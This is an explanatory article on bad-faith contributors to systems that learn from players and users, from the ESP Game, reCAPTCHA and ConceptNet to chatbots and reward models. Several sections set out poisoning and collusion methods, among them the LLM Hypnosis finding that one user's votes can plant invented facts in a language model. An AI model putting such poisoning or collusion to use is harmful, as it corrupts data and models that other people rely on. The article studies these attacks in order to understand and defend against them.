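# Adversarial and prankster players in systems that learn from gameplay

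## How systems learn from players, and what a bad contributor can change

A game with a purpose produces data that a computer system needs, such as image labels or facts, as a by-product of people playing for entertainment. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn popularised the idea in the 2000s with titles such as the ESP Game, which accepted a word as a label for a picture when two strangers both typed it. His case rested on how much time people spend playing games. People spent about nine billion hours on Solitaire in 2003. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) recounts that, at that rate, 6.8 hours of play worldwide equalled the labour of building the Empire State Building. The same paper revisits games as a source of human data for machine learning, and argues that the main difficulty is getting useful data without spoiling people's reasons for playing.

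Chatbots, volunteer-edited maps and AI assistants also learn from the people who use them. Anyone whose play, edits, messages or ratings can change what such a system learns is a contributor to it. These systems need strangers for things the computer doesn't know or can't do, so the computer often can't tell when a stranger is wrong. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately puts false or harmful material in the data a system learns from, but much of the bad input in games and on open websites has more ordinary causes.

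### Five kinds of input

A false input can affect one item or many, depending on how the system uses it. A label describes an item, for example as a picture of a dog or an offensive message. If the system only stores labels, one false label can make a search for dogs return the wrong picture. If the system uses labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, the false label also makes the classifier slightly more likely to misjudge similar items.

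Stated facts and edits change a system more directly, because the contributor writes the content and there may be nothing to average it against. A single false entry can become what the system has learned, and it reaches everyone who looks it up or copies the database. *Defacing the map* (Ballatore, 2014), a study of vandalism on volunteer-made maps, describes Afghan students who gave joke names such as "Hillbilly Hameed" to streets in OpenStreetMap, a world map that anyone can edit. The names later appeared in Apple Maps.

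Some systems record how players behave and copy it. A player who rams other cars at every corner adds examples of ramming to the recordings, so a computer-controlled driver trained to imitate them will ram somewhat more often at similar corners.

Chatbots can similarly learn how people talk from what users type. A system that stores and reuses lines may repeat an insult word for word, while a model trained on the transcript may become slightly more likely to give insulting replies. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, point out that a chatbot can learn to mimic its human partners without labels. This is convenient, but it means that no contributor has marked any of the material as good or bad.

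Ratings and rewards are judgements of the system's own actions. A false one makes the system more likely to repeat a bad action or drop a good one. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which responses people would rate as good, then use its predictions to train the main model. A false rating in the reward model's training data can therefore affect its predictions for responses that nobody rated.

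Ratings can be abused too, although they seem the safest of the five because the user of an assistant does not write the response and can only choose what to ask and how to vote. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found, in tests on small language models, that one user's votes could teach a model invented facts, which it then repeated in contexts quite unlike those where the votes had been cast. A large crowd of honest users also offers less protection than it seems to. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of poisoned examples depends more on their absolute number than on their share of the data.

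### Motives and the traces they leave

Careless contributors make mostly unrelated errors. These do the least damage, partly because a person who answers a yes/no question at random is right half the time. In simulations by Ju and colleagues, a classifier had an error rate of 16% when half the users supplying its training data were careless, and 31% when those users deliberately reversed most of their answers.

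People who cheat for points want quick answers that the system will accept. *M-GWAP* (2019), a paper on a game for annotating mental states, describes two ways to do it: players sit side by side and share answers, or one player answers the same item repeatedly. Both leave repeated answers in the data. Research on paid work, where people cheat for money instead of points, gives a more detailed picture. For *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2015), Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues surveyed 1,000 online workers and sorted the bad answers by hand. The crudest cheats pasted the same text into several boxes or typed gibberish, and they finished fastest. More careful ones followed the format but ignored the question, for instance by entering "one, two, three" in fields meant for keywords, and took longer.

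The survey also contained two test questions whose right answers the researchers already knew, and 432 workers failed at least one. Of the 568 who passed both, 233 still gave faulty answers elsewhere, and over a fifth of those 233 were careful cheats. Some honest but inattentive workers failed a test question but answered the rest properly.

A prankster gives false or offensive input for amusement, without material gain. Pranksters often want an audience, so their work tends to be conspicuous. Ballatore describes a user of the mapping site WikiMapia who renamed London and Paris after his small hometown, and another mapper who drew an imaginary town in Illinois. Some pranks are meant to pass as real, and these may last. A Danish student's article on an invented municipality survived on Wikipedia for 20 months and was translated into other languages. Bored or frustrated newcomers mostly delete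 things or move points haphazardly, which other mappers often cannot distinguish from accidents.

Contributors who seek gain repeatedly favour the same beneficiary. On maps, this ranges from bulk advertising by automated accounts to small distortions, such as tagging a night club as a tourist attraction. The small distortions are hard to filter because most of the entry is true.

Organised saboteurs use many accounts against one target. In July 2012, for example, a group of WikiMapia users repeatedly removed or obscured military sites in Syria. If a system relies on agreement between contributors, the natural tactic is to collude on the same false input so that it looks like independent confirmation. Commercial sabotage seems to be rarer than volunteers fear. Ballatore judged it the least likely kind of map vandalism, and the best-known allegation concerned edits from Google's network that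 seem to have been made by low-ranking contractors acting on their own.

These motives overlap in practice, and a system receives only the input. In their work on dialogue systems, Ju and colleagues avoid separating the motives by using "troll" broadly, both for users who deliberately give a learning system bad input or feedback and for unengaged users whose wrong labels may come from laziness or mistakes. Whether someone meant harm has to be inferred. Gadiraju and colleagues concede that they measure malice only from the answers, without access to the intention behind them. A defence therefore has to rely on patterns such as speed, repetition, a common beneficiary or a sudden cluster of identical answers.

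### Corrupted learning and provoked replies

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning takes place during training and changes the model. Other attacks use a carefully chosen input to get a wrong or harmful output from a model that has already been trained. A chatbot that says something vile after an hour of goading, for example, may not have learned anything from the conversation.

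In practice, a player has changed the system if a different person, in a fresh session, would get a different answer because of what that player did. If the model's parameters are fixed and the system keeps no shared memory, an offensive reply doesn't carry over into other conversations, however widely its screenshot circulates. In the case of Tay, the public chatbot that turned abusive within a day in 2016, a screenshot alone is not enough to establish whether users had changed the system or only provoked a reply within one conversation.

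When a company uses its conversation logs to train the next version of a model, a reply that someone provoked last month may become a training example this month. The attack that Hillel and colleagues studied depends on this reuse. The user gets the model to produce a false statement and then rates it highly.

### Online learning and batch retraining

In online learning, a system updates as input arrives, with no review in between. In batch retraining, the operators collect input over a period, filter it, then train and test a new version before releasing it.

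*Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, gives the standard online rule. Leaving out a term that restrains the size of the weights, it reads

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ∇L(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here w stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for the latest item, y for the contributor's answer and L for the model's error on that answer. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so the update moves w the opposite way, with step size η. If y is false, the update moves the model towards the false answer before the next person arrives.

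Suppose a system scores phrases from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), and each new rating moves a phrase's score a tenth of the way towards that rating. If a slur starts at 0, seven consecutive false ratings of 1 raise its score to 1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.52, and the system treats it as acceptable. A batch system that averages a week's 1,000 ratings, including the same seven false ones, would give the slur a score of 0.007.

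Online learning recovers quickly, since seven honest ratings would bring the score back to about 0.25, but that may not help a public system much. The 2019 survey distinguishes attacks whose damage counts only at the end of training from attacks on a model that is evaluated throughout. A live chatbot is evaluated throughout, so a prankster who spoils it for one afternoon has succeeded.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, observed that most earlier work had assumed a fixed training set, and that attacks on streams of data were not well understood. In a simple model that *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) analyses, accuracy falls dramatically once the attack passes a critical strength. This suggests that accuracy may drop suddenly rather than gradually, but it doesn't predict what would happen in any particular game, because the attacker in the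 model can intercept and alter the data stream, which is more power than an ordinary player has.

Batch retraining allows time for inspection but slows learning, and a false input that gets past the filter stays in the released model until the next version. Hillel and colleagues say that language model providers work this way, periodically updating their models from accumulated user feedback. Open maps and encyclopedias are closer to online updating, even where no model is involved. An edit to OpenStreetMap is visible at once, and correcting an error depends on another volunteer noticing it.

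### What a majority vote can and cannot remove

The most common protection against bad labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose five contributors answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are. All five are right with probability 0.8⁵, about 0.33. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, about 0.41, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², about 0.20. Adding these, the majority is right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single contributor.

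If two of the five agree to give the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three of the others are, which has probability 0.8³, or about 51%. One honest person alone would be right 80% of the time. If the same two people had answered by tossing coins, the majority would still have been right about 82% of the time. Voting reduces error when mistakes are independent because they tend to cancel out, but coordinated mistakes add up.

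Recruiting more voters helps only if the number of colluders does not grow in proportion. If colluders remain two-fifths of the crowd and the other voters are right 80% of the time, right answers make up on average 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of all votes. Because this is less than half, a larger crowd makes the majority less likely to be right. With 25 voters, ten of them colluding, the majority is right about 40% of the time.

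The form of the question also affects how easily saboteurs can pass an agreement check, which accepts an input only when separate contributors give the same one. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two saboteurs will agree on it without coordinating. An open question, such as what to call a picture, has many wrong answers, so uncoordinated jokers rarely match and the check discards nearly all of their inputs. To get past it, they must settle on a word beforehand. In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar drew a related distinction between disruption, where any wrong or missing answer will do, and manipulation, where the attackers want a particular one. Only manipulation requires a common plan, which can create what they call "an artificial appearance of agreement".

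They also tried paying workers to agree on a chosen answer. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, they posted a five-cent task that sent workers to a second task, apparently from another employer, and told them what to answer there. When the second task showed the clearly written word "length" and the instruction was to type "sun", many workers dropped out, but 28% of those who completed it typed "sun". The instruction worked far better when the word was an ambiguous scrawl. Workers given no instruction most often read the scrawl as "gun", but with the instruction, "sun" became the most popular answer. Collusion appears to be easiest when honest people are unsure, which is also when a system most needs their votes.

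Test questions can expose a bad contributor even when the majority is wrong, but someone has to prepare the answers in advance. More elaborate schemes weight each vote by a statistical estimate of the contributor's reliability, which must come from known answers or from agreement with others.

### What counts as evidence that a defence worked

A plausible argument that cheating would be difficult is only a reason to try a defence. A count of blocked contributions is weak evidence that it works, because the count does not show how many of them were bad or how many bad ones got through. A measured error rate in the accepted data is better because it shows how clean the data was, although a low rate may only mean that nobody attacked. The strongest evidence is a comparison of the same system on the same bad input, with and without the defence.

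Ju and colleagues provide a good example of how to test a filter. They trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe messages, using data in which half the users were simulated trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, and tested it on separate, correctly labelled messages. Without a filter, the error rate was 31%. The best filter, which judged each message and also its sender's overall record, cut it to 12%. Because the researchers had planted the false labels themselves, they could also remove all of them, which lowered the error rate to 8%, roughly the best any filter could achieve. Only 54% of what the best filter discarded was bad, so counting removals would have been badly misleading.

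Filtering can also increase error. With no trolls present, training on everything gave 4% error, and several filters raised this to 5% or 6% by discarding honest work. When the trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe, no filter improved on the 21% error of unfiltered training. Most made it worse, and the one that removed whole users raised it to 38%.

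## The ESP Game, Google Image Labeler and reCAPTCHA: labels accepted when strangers agree

The ESP Game opened on the web in August 2003. It paired players who did not know each other's identity and could not communicate. Both saw the same picture and typed words until they had one in common. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, the 2004 paper by von Ahn and Dabbish that introduced the game, gives an example in which one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse". Because both have typed "purse", it becomes a label for the picture, both players score, and the next picture appears. A pair had two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures, and could skip one only if both players pressed the pass button.

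Players were told to guess what their partner was typing, not to describe the picture. For strangers, describing the picture was the easiest way to do this, because it was all they had in common. Partners who had agreed on a word beforehand could score without looking at the picture.

### The safeguards

Von Ahn and Dabbish expected some people to try to pair up with themselves or with friends. The server held new arrivals until the next 30-second mark and paired them at random, so friends who logged in together would probably get different partners. It also never paired two players with the same network address, which prevented one person from playing both sides in two browser windows unless they had two internet connections.

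Von Ahn and Dabbish also considered a larger scheme, in which someone posts a plan on a popular website and a crowd of players types "a" for every picture. Their main defense was to have the server replay someone's guesses from an earlier game, with the original timing, as the partner of a person playing alone. This began as a way to keep the game going when few people were online, but it also defeats the plan because an honest player's recorded guesses won't include "a". They proposed watching the average time that pairs took to agree and bringing in many recorded partners if it fell sharply. They wrote that this would make cheating impossible, which is true only if the recordings come from honest games.

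Taboo words served mainly to collect a variety of labels. Once players had agreed on a label, it appeared beside the picture and later pairs could not use it. A picture could display up to six taboo words. Von Ahn (2006) reports in *Games with a Purpose* that pictures with more taboo words were also worth more points. The rule limited colluders to using a word once per picture, but they could use it again on the next one. The 2004 paper therefore suggested making each agreed word taboo for the rest of the pair's session. Colluders could evade this by typing "one" for the first picture, "two" for the second and so on.

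Repeated agreement was meant to block that trick as well. A word becomes a label only after a minimum number of pairs have matched on it. The paper mentions thresholds from one pair to forty, but the version then running used one, so a single colluding pair could attach any word it liked.

In a talk at Google in July 2006, von Ahn described a stricter arrangement. Some images served as test questions, and the system kept a player's other guesses only if the player labelled those correctly. Someone who types "a" for everything fails the test. A label also needed several agreements. If a wrong label gets past the test images with probability x, it survives N agreements with probability xᴺ. This formula assumes independent errors, so it does not cover collusion.

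### How good the labels were

In the game's first four months, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the quality of these labels in three ways.

They searched for ten labels drawn at random from those attached to more than eight pictures, and every picture returned suited its label. They then asked 15 people who had not played during the trial to describe 20 pictures in six words each. For every picture, the game's labels included the three words these people used most often, and at least five of the game's six labels appeared in their descriptions. Another 15 people judged the first six labels on each of 20 pictures. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and that 0.1 of the six, or 1.7%, had nothing to do with it.

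These results are good for ordinary play but provide little evidence about sabotage, since nobody planted false labels and nothing suggests that an organised group had attacked the game by then. The samples were also small. The last two tests each used 20 pictures from the 1,023 that had more than five labels at the time, so those pictures had already been through several successful rounds.

Von Ahn and Dabbish argued that the labels could improve image search even if some were meaningless. Image search at the time relied on the text around a picture, and Google's first result for "car" was a map of Chicago.

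### How many colluders it takes

If a share f of the players have agreed on a word, a random pair consists of two colluders with probability f². If a label needs k pairs, the probability that the first k pairs to see the picture are all colluders is f²ᵏ.

| Pairs needed (k) | 10% of players collude | 50% of players collude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 1.6% |
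| 10 | effectively zero | 0.0001% |

Three agreements reduce the risk to one in a million if 10% of players collude, but it takes ten if 50% do. Each extra agreement also makes honest labels slower to collect.

These figures overstate the protection, because the ESP Game keeps a running count of the pairs that agree on each label. An honest pair that agrees on "dog" does not cancel a colluding pair's vote for "a". If 20 pairs see a picture and any two of them can establish a label, colluders who make up 10% of players will succeed on about 1.7% of pictures, compared with 0.01% in the table. If half the players collude, they will succeed on about 98%. Raising the threshold to three pairs lowers these figures to 0.1% and 91%, so repeated agreement works well against a small minority of colluders but hardly at all against half the players.

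The chance of two colluders being paired depends on their share of the people online at that moment. A few dozen people who arrive together on a quiet night could be half the players, even if they are a tiny part of the total membership. Recorded partners help because they reduce the number of live pairs. If nine games in ten use honest recordings, colluding pairs become ten times rarer.

The arithmetic also assumes that players need to agree beforehand. Yu and Yan, in *Security Design in Human Computation Games*, showed how two strangers could reach an agreement during play. In an early version of their game, in which pairs label pictures as cats or dogs, a light showed when a player could guess again. With only two possible answers, a player could often work out from the light and the result what the partner had typed. One player could then signal that they would press the same key every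 time, and the other could join in. Yu and Yan removed the light, allowed one guess per round and made a pair lose the round if it was the first to disagree.

They also explained why the ESP Game's rules would fail on such a task. If one player types both "cat" and "dog", any answer from the other produces a match. Taboo words worsen the problem, because the correct label is usually the first to become taboo, which leaves only the wrong one.

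### Junk words in Google Image Labeler

Google licensed the ESP Game and launched its own version, Google Image Labeler, on 31 August 2006. Each round lasted 90 seconds. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2006) praised the design, arguing that anonymous partners could not collude in advance and that 90 seconds was too short to devise a signalling system.

Before the end of September, players were complaining that their partners kept typing "carcinoma", "accretion", "bequeathing", "forbearance", "googley" or "diphosphonate" for unrelated pictures. Many of their reports are in the comments on *Google Image Labeler Game*, a blog post by Cutts, a Google engineer.

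Most of the comments describe guesses, which do no harm to the labels unless a partner matches them, but two suggest that players did match on junk words. One player saw "diphosphonate" listed as an off-limits word, Google's term for a taboo word, on a picture it did not fit. Off-limits words were labels that earlier players had agreed on, so this one had probably passed the agreement check. Another player, stuck on what was apparently a picture of a stamp, pasted in the whole list of junk words and scored with "bequeathing". The partner had guessed "bequeathing", "yellow" and "stamp".

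So the junk words produced at least one match, and probably at least one label. The comments do not show how many pictures received such labels or whether Google's search results changed, and Google does not appear to have published a count.

Players could only guess who was entering the words. Some blamed spammers trying to attract traffic to pages carrying expensive advertisements, since "carcinoma" was a valuable advertising keyword. That explains "carcinoma" better than "googley". Others suspected that Google's own program was typing the words, to stand in for a missing partner or to experiment on the players. They pointed out that the junk words came first and appeared almost as soon as the picture did, faster than anyone could type them. This suggests a program or a quick paste from the clipboard, but it doesn't show who was responsible. One player thought the game was replacing misspellings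 with these words.

Another commenter, Jim Schrempp, offered the explanation that best fits the evidence. He concluded that the words were a rendezvous strategy, a fixed set of answers on which players who knew the list could meet. A list is more useful than a single word because the off-limits rule blocks a word once it has become a label, and players can then move on to the next. Players could learn the words without conspiring, by seeing them a few times among their partners' guesses, which Google displayed. Some adopted them for fun or for points, and one commenter announced a plan to enter "miscellany" on as many pictures as possible to see whether it would spread. The displayed guesses let players signal to each other, which Shostack + Friends had thought impossible.

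Most of what is known about Google's response comes from players who noticed changes in the game. In the first months, players could see a partner's guesses during a round by moving the mouse over the picture. Google later showed the guesses only after the round. By 7 February 2007 it was filtering out the known junk words, and some pictures that had become cues for those words came with an immediate message that the partner wanted to pass. In March it temporarily removed those pictures. By May a round lasted two minutes, and a match earned 50 to 150 points depending on how specific the word was.

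The flood of these words reportedly stopped. Filtering them was easy because hardly any honest player would call a flower "diphosphonate", so Google could delete the word everywhere and lose almost no valid labels. A group that had settled on "sky" would have been much harder to detect. Google closed the game in September 2011. It revived the name in 2016 for a version in which users checked whether pictures belonged in a given category instead of matching a partner's word.

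### False answers to reCAPTCHA

Von Ahn's next large labelling project collected labels through CAPTCHAs, so it did not depend on people wanting to play. A CAPTCHA is a test, usually a distorted word to type, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) described a version that also helped to digitise old books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in the dictionary, the system showed it to web users alongside a control word with a known answer. A user who typed the control word correctly passed the test, and the system recorded their other answer as a vote.

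Each human answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. The system accepted a spelling once it had 2.5 votes. Two people who agreed with one of the programs were enough, but an answer that neither program had produced needed three people. If the first three people gave the same answer and both programs had read something else, the word also became a control word for later users. On 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, the method was 99.1% accurate, compared with 83.5% for one of the recognition programs alone.

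The paper said that saboteurs might flood the database with false answers, but called such an attack infeasible because a program guessing three control words at random, from a list of over 100,000, would succeed once in 10¹⁵ attempts. This calculation applies only to programs that cannot read the words, since a person can type the control word correctly and enter a false answer for the other.

In April 2009 users of the message board 4chan tried that while manipulating *Time* magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people. Their programs cast thousands of votes a minute until *Time* added reCAPTCHA, which stopped them at once. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes how the group first tried and failed to read the distorted words by computer. The group then decided to type the control word correctly and always answer "penis" for the unknown word. If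 enough unknown words acquired that answer, the voting programs could use it to get through again. The group also liked the idea that the word would turn up at random in digitised books for years.

Von Ahn told Music Machinery that the system served over 400 million tests a week, while the group had submitted about 200,000. Even if all of these contained the false word and fell in one week, they would have been one answer in 2,000. The chance that the first three people to see a given word were all saboteurs would then be one in eight billion (2,000³). Some words needed more than three answers, which gave the saboteurs a few more chances, but the expected number of corrupted words that week would still be below one. With a hundred times as many false answers, about one word in 8,000 would go wrong this way. This is consistent with von Ahn's estimate that the group would have needed at least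 100 times more to have a noticeable effect.

These saboteurs could read the control words, so the check did not stop them, but it did force them to work by hand, which kept the number of false answers small. The system then spread those answers over a very large pool of words. Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, said the system also had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. When a reader objected that an inoffensive word like "cabbage" would have worked just as well, Maurer replied that the ban on offensive answers was only one of several filters, and that even without it a false result was essentially impossible.

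Nobody has shown that the attack changed any digitised text. The evidence that it failed consists of the operators' account and the arithmetic, which is convincing for an attack of this size. That evidence does not include an inspection of the words transcribed that month.

The group soon gave up on the false word because the poll was about to close, and voted by hand. About a dozen core members, with some help from other 4chan users, together cast up to 200 votes a minute. Their few hundred thousand entries were a tiny share of reCAPTCHA's database but enough to rearrange the poll. 4chan's founder, known as moot, finished first, and the initials of the top 21 candidates spelled "marblecake also the game". *Time* still wrote that its technical team had detected and extinguished several attempts to hack the vote. BetaNews' *Dear Time Magazine* (2009) ridiculed that claim by pointing readers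 to the initials.

### Honest players and obvious words

Players who followed every rule could also make the labels less useful. In the forum thread *Google Image Labeler*, a player posting as riospace (2006) noticed that good partners soon settled on the least descriptive word. They would type "women" for a picture of Angelina Jolie because it was faster and so earned a higher score. The label is accurate but does little to improve image search.

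Jain and Parkes (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, proved that such play is a stable outcome in a simplified model of the ESP Game. Each player first chooses an effort level. A low-effort player thinks only of the most common words for the picture, while a higher-effort player also draws on rarer ones. The player then decides in what order to enter the resulting list of d words. A word on both players' lists produces a match at the later of its two positions. Jain and Parkes assumed that players want the earliest possible match and don't care which word produces it.

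Suppose a picture has three possible labels, "man", "beard" and "sailor", which come to mind with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. Each player thinks of two different words, and the partner always enters the more common one first. The partner's first word will be "man" about 84% of the time and "beard" about 16% of the time. It will never be "sailor", since the partner's other word is always more common. A player who has thought of "man" and "sailor" should therefore start with "man".

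Jain and Parkes showed that this reasoning holds for any set of word frequencies. If one player makes a low effort and enters common words first, the other player's best response is to do the same. This is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who departs from it alone does worse on average. The reason is that rare words reduce the chance of an early match. Laziness doesn't explain the result, because the model doesn't penalize high effort.

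A player may still regret entering the most common word first. If one player has "man" and "beard" and the other has "beard" and "sailor", doing so delays their match to the second position. But neither can see the other's list, so entering common words first remains the best policy.

Jain and Parkes then considered players who prefer to match on rare words and care about speed only second. For these players, neither entering common words first, as before, nor entering rare words first is always the best reply. The best reply depends on exactly how much more the rare words are worth. The paper shows that a change in scoring can remove the guarantee of obvious labels, but not which scores would produce good ones. It also leaves out taboo words, the game's remedy for obvious labels.

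A test on the live Google game suggests that the remedy was weak. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that played with human partners without looking at the pictures. It used only the off-limits words on the screen. For each possible next label t, given the set T of off-limits words, it calculated

P(t | T) ∝ P(t) × ∏ P(s | t), taken over every word s in T

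It multiplied how common a word t was overall by how often each off-limits word had appeared before t on other pictures. When the off-limits words were "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels" and "vehicle", then matched on "truck" for 120 points.

Over 205 games, the program matched its partner on 69% of the 1,335 pictures, and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word. These figures imply a match on only about one in ten of the pictures with no off-limits words. The off-limits words were supposed to push players towards new information, but the program used them to choose what to type.

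Robertson and colleagues had not set out to cheat, and the program's labels were mostly sensible. Its matches were typically the second or third word the human partner entered. But agreement is weak evidence that both players looked at the picture if one of them can match labels without seeing it. A saboteur could use the same method to appear honest or to collect points with little effort.

The researchers also measured how surprising each label was in bits, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the program assigned to the label. The first label on a picture averaged 9.2 bits and the fifth only 7.5. Players' later guesses were more surprising, averaging 8.7 bits for the first guess on a picture and 11.7 for the fifth and later ones, but the game usually stopped at an obvious match before it could use them.

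Google meant its scale of 50 to 150 points to reward specific words, but Robertson and colleagues found that the points were only weakly related to a word's rarity. When they set the program to maximise its score instead of its number of matches, it still chose the same first word 95% of the time. They proposed awarding points according to how unpredictable a label was given those already on the picture, so that "red" would earn little beside "sunset" and "sky" but more beside "face" and "nose". They also suggested a delay of several seconds before common words could count as a match, or hiding the off-limits words.

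In *Don't Look Here*, Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) tested a form of the last idea with 40 volunteers and 15 pictures. Half the volunteers saw the taboo words as usual. The others learned that a word was taboo only when they typed it. The labels for each picture had an average similarity in meaning of 0.24 when the taboo words were visible and 0.17 when they were hidden, so hiding them produced more varied labels. Visible taboo words may have brought related words to mind, or players may have deliberately used them as hints about what a partner would type next.

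## Open Mind Common Sense and Verbosity: everyday facts from volunteers and players

A false statement can do more damage than a wrong label, because a reasoning program will combine it with true ones. Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, began collecting everyday facts from web volunteers in 2000. Its organisers wanted facts so obvious that people seldom write them down, for example that chairs are for sitting on. Havasi, who helped found the project, recalls in her account of it, *Open Mind Common Sense*, that she described the method as "harnessing the power of bored people on the internet".

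### What volunteers typed

*The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) describes a website with about 25 activities. Volunteers completed templates in some, such as "A hammer is for ____" or "Somewhere you find a bed is ____", and wrote freely in others. One activity showed a two-line story, "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor", and volunteers supplied facts a reader would need to understand it, such as "People with colds sneeze". By the time of the paper, about 8,000 people had contributed about 400,000 pieces of knowledge, an average of about 50 each.

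The templates made sentences easier for a program to interpret, but Singh worried that they would capture only a small part of what people know. He therefore kept free text as well. When he sorted the sentences into about 90 patterns, a third fitted none of them. This probably gave some accidental protection against jokes, because a program could do little with a rambling joke in free text. But a volunteer who completed "A hammer is for" with "curing toothache" produced a false statement that a program could use.

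Singh demonstrated how a program could use the sentences with a small search engine that reasoned in English. Given the query "My cat is sick", it reached a better query in four main steps:

1. A cat is a kind of pet, so the user's pet is sick.
2. People care about their pets, so the user wants the pet to be healthy.
3. A veterinarian helps sick pets, and so makes them healthy.
4. A veterinarian is a kind of person, and calling a person is something the user can do, so the program searches for "call a veterinarian".

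Suppose a prankster adds the sentence "A plumber helps sick pets", and the database already contains the fact that a plumber is a kind of person. Every rule that applied to the veterinarian now applies to the plumber, so the program can also conclude "call a plumber". The prankster needs only one false sentence and no knowledge of the rules. Singh pointed out that the steps are easy to read, which should make the database easier to debug. That would help someone trace the bad advice to the plumber sentence, but only after they noticed it was bad.

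Singh and colleagues also checked the quality of the collection in another 2002 paper, *Open Mind Common Sense: Knowledge Acquisition from the General Public*. Human judges rated a sample of the sentences and found 75% largely true, 82% largely objective and 85% largely sensible, so at least 10% were largely sensible but not largely true.

These ratings measure how much was wrong but don't explain why. A judge who reads "Cats rule the world" can mark it as untrue but can't tell whether its author was joking, expressing a fondness for cats or repeating a line from a cartoon. Nonsense, too, may come from a vandal, a child or someone who misunderstood the activity. The figures are best read as the combined rate of errors, opinions and jokes on a site that anyone could use.

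### How ConceptNet scored the sentences

The project's researchers built ConceptNet, a network of concepts, from these sentences. Each link, or assertion, joins two concepts by a named relation. For example, "Chairs are for sitting on" becomes a "used for" link from "chair" to "sit". Liu and Singh (2004) reported in *ConceptNet* that a program had generated 1.6 million assertions from 700,000 sentences by more than 14,000 authors. That is more than two assertions per sentence, so one false sentence could produce several false links.

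The program could also introduce errors. If it overlooked the "not" in "A whale is not a fish", an honest volunteer would appear to have contributed a falsehood. In April 2009 the project's website began to show volunteers both the typed statement and the assertion the program derived from it, and let them vote on each. A vote against only the assertion suggested that the program had misread the statement. A vote against the statement suggested that its author had entered something false, though it didn't show whether this was a mistake or a joke.

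Volunteers can vote on statements only if they can read them. Havasi, Speer and Alonso, who presented the third version of ConceptNet, made it easier to turn its links back into ordinary English. Votes contributed to a score for each statement, and a score of 1 meant, in effect, that only the statement's author supported it.

Most of the database seems to have been at or near that level. *Verbosity, and one meeeelion sentences* (2009), a post on ConceptNet's blog, gives totals that can be used to estimate how often people entered the same fact. The English collection had passed a million sentences. The program could interpret about 542,600 of them, which yielded about 504,700 different assertions. If each interpreted sentence produced one assertion, only about 37,900 sentences repeated an assertion already in the collection, so at least 92% of the assertions were entered only once.

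An agreement check like the ESP Game's would therefore have discarded nearly everything, because two strangers asked for a fact about dogs may never give the same one, whereas a picture of a dog suggests only a few obvious words. Because repetition was so rare, a prankster could have entered the same false fact from two accounts and given it more apparent support than nine-tenths of the database had, leaving votes aside.

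The project's later maintainers also judged some contributors by their whole record. According to the notes on ConceptNet 5.8, released in 2020, they filtered out "a few particularly unhelpful contributors and topic areas" from Open Mind Common Sense. Filtering by user suits a database in which most facts have only one author, because that person's other entries may be the only evidence of whether a fact is reliable. "Unhelpful" could describe either a vandal or a sincere volunteer who kept misunderstanding the templates, and the maintainers did not need to know which in order to filter out the entries.

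### Verbosity's rules

Verbosity, a 2006 game from von Ahn's research group, collected the same kind of fact from people who were playing to win. According to *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), the server paired two players at random as narrator and guesser. The narrator saw a secret word, such as "laptop", and wrote clues like "it has a keyboard" by choosing a sentence template and filling the gap. The clues could not contain the secret word. The guesser typed guesses from the clues, and both players scored when a guess was right. They alternated roles for six minutes.

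Verbosity's design relies on true facts being the narrator's quickest way to convey the word. A narrator who types nonsense will usually baffle the guesser and score nothing, so the game discourages the laziest kind of cheating. But a correct guess shows only that the clues were informative, not that they were true.

Suppose the guesser is considering 100 equally likely words. The true clue "it is an animal" fits 20 of them, so the guesser has a one-in-20 chance of being right. A hint that the word rhymes with "hat" fits only four, so the chance is one in four. The rhyme makes a correct guess five times as likely, which helps a player who wants points, but it contains no fact about the world.

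Unlike players of the ESP Game, Verbosity's narrators could type messages to their partners. Random pairing still separated friends, but two strangers who both wanted to score quickly needed no prior agreement, because the narrator could type a spelling hint that any English speaker would understand.

### A false clue on its way to the database

In August 2009 the ConceptNet team imported nearly 200,000 statements from Verbosity, about a fifth of the English collection at the time. The import added kinds of facts that the volunteer site had never asked for, including "is not" statements and comparisons such as "X is about the same size as Y". In its post, the team called the data "rather noisy in places". Speer, Havasi and Surana (2010) examined the data in *Using Verbosity* and found rhymes, spelling hints and other clues that helped players win but weren't true.

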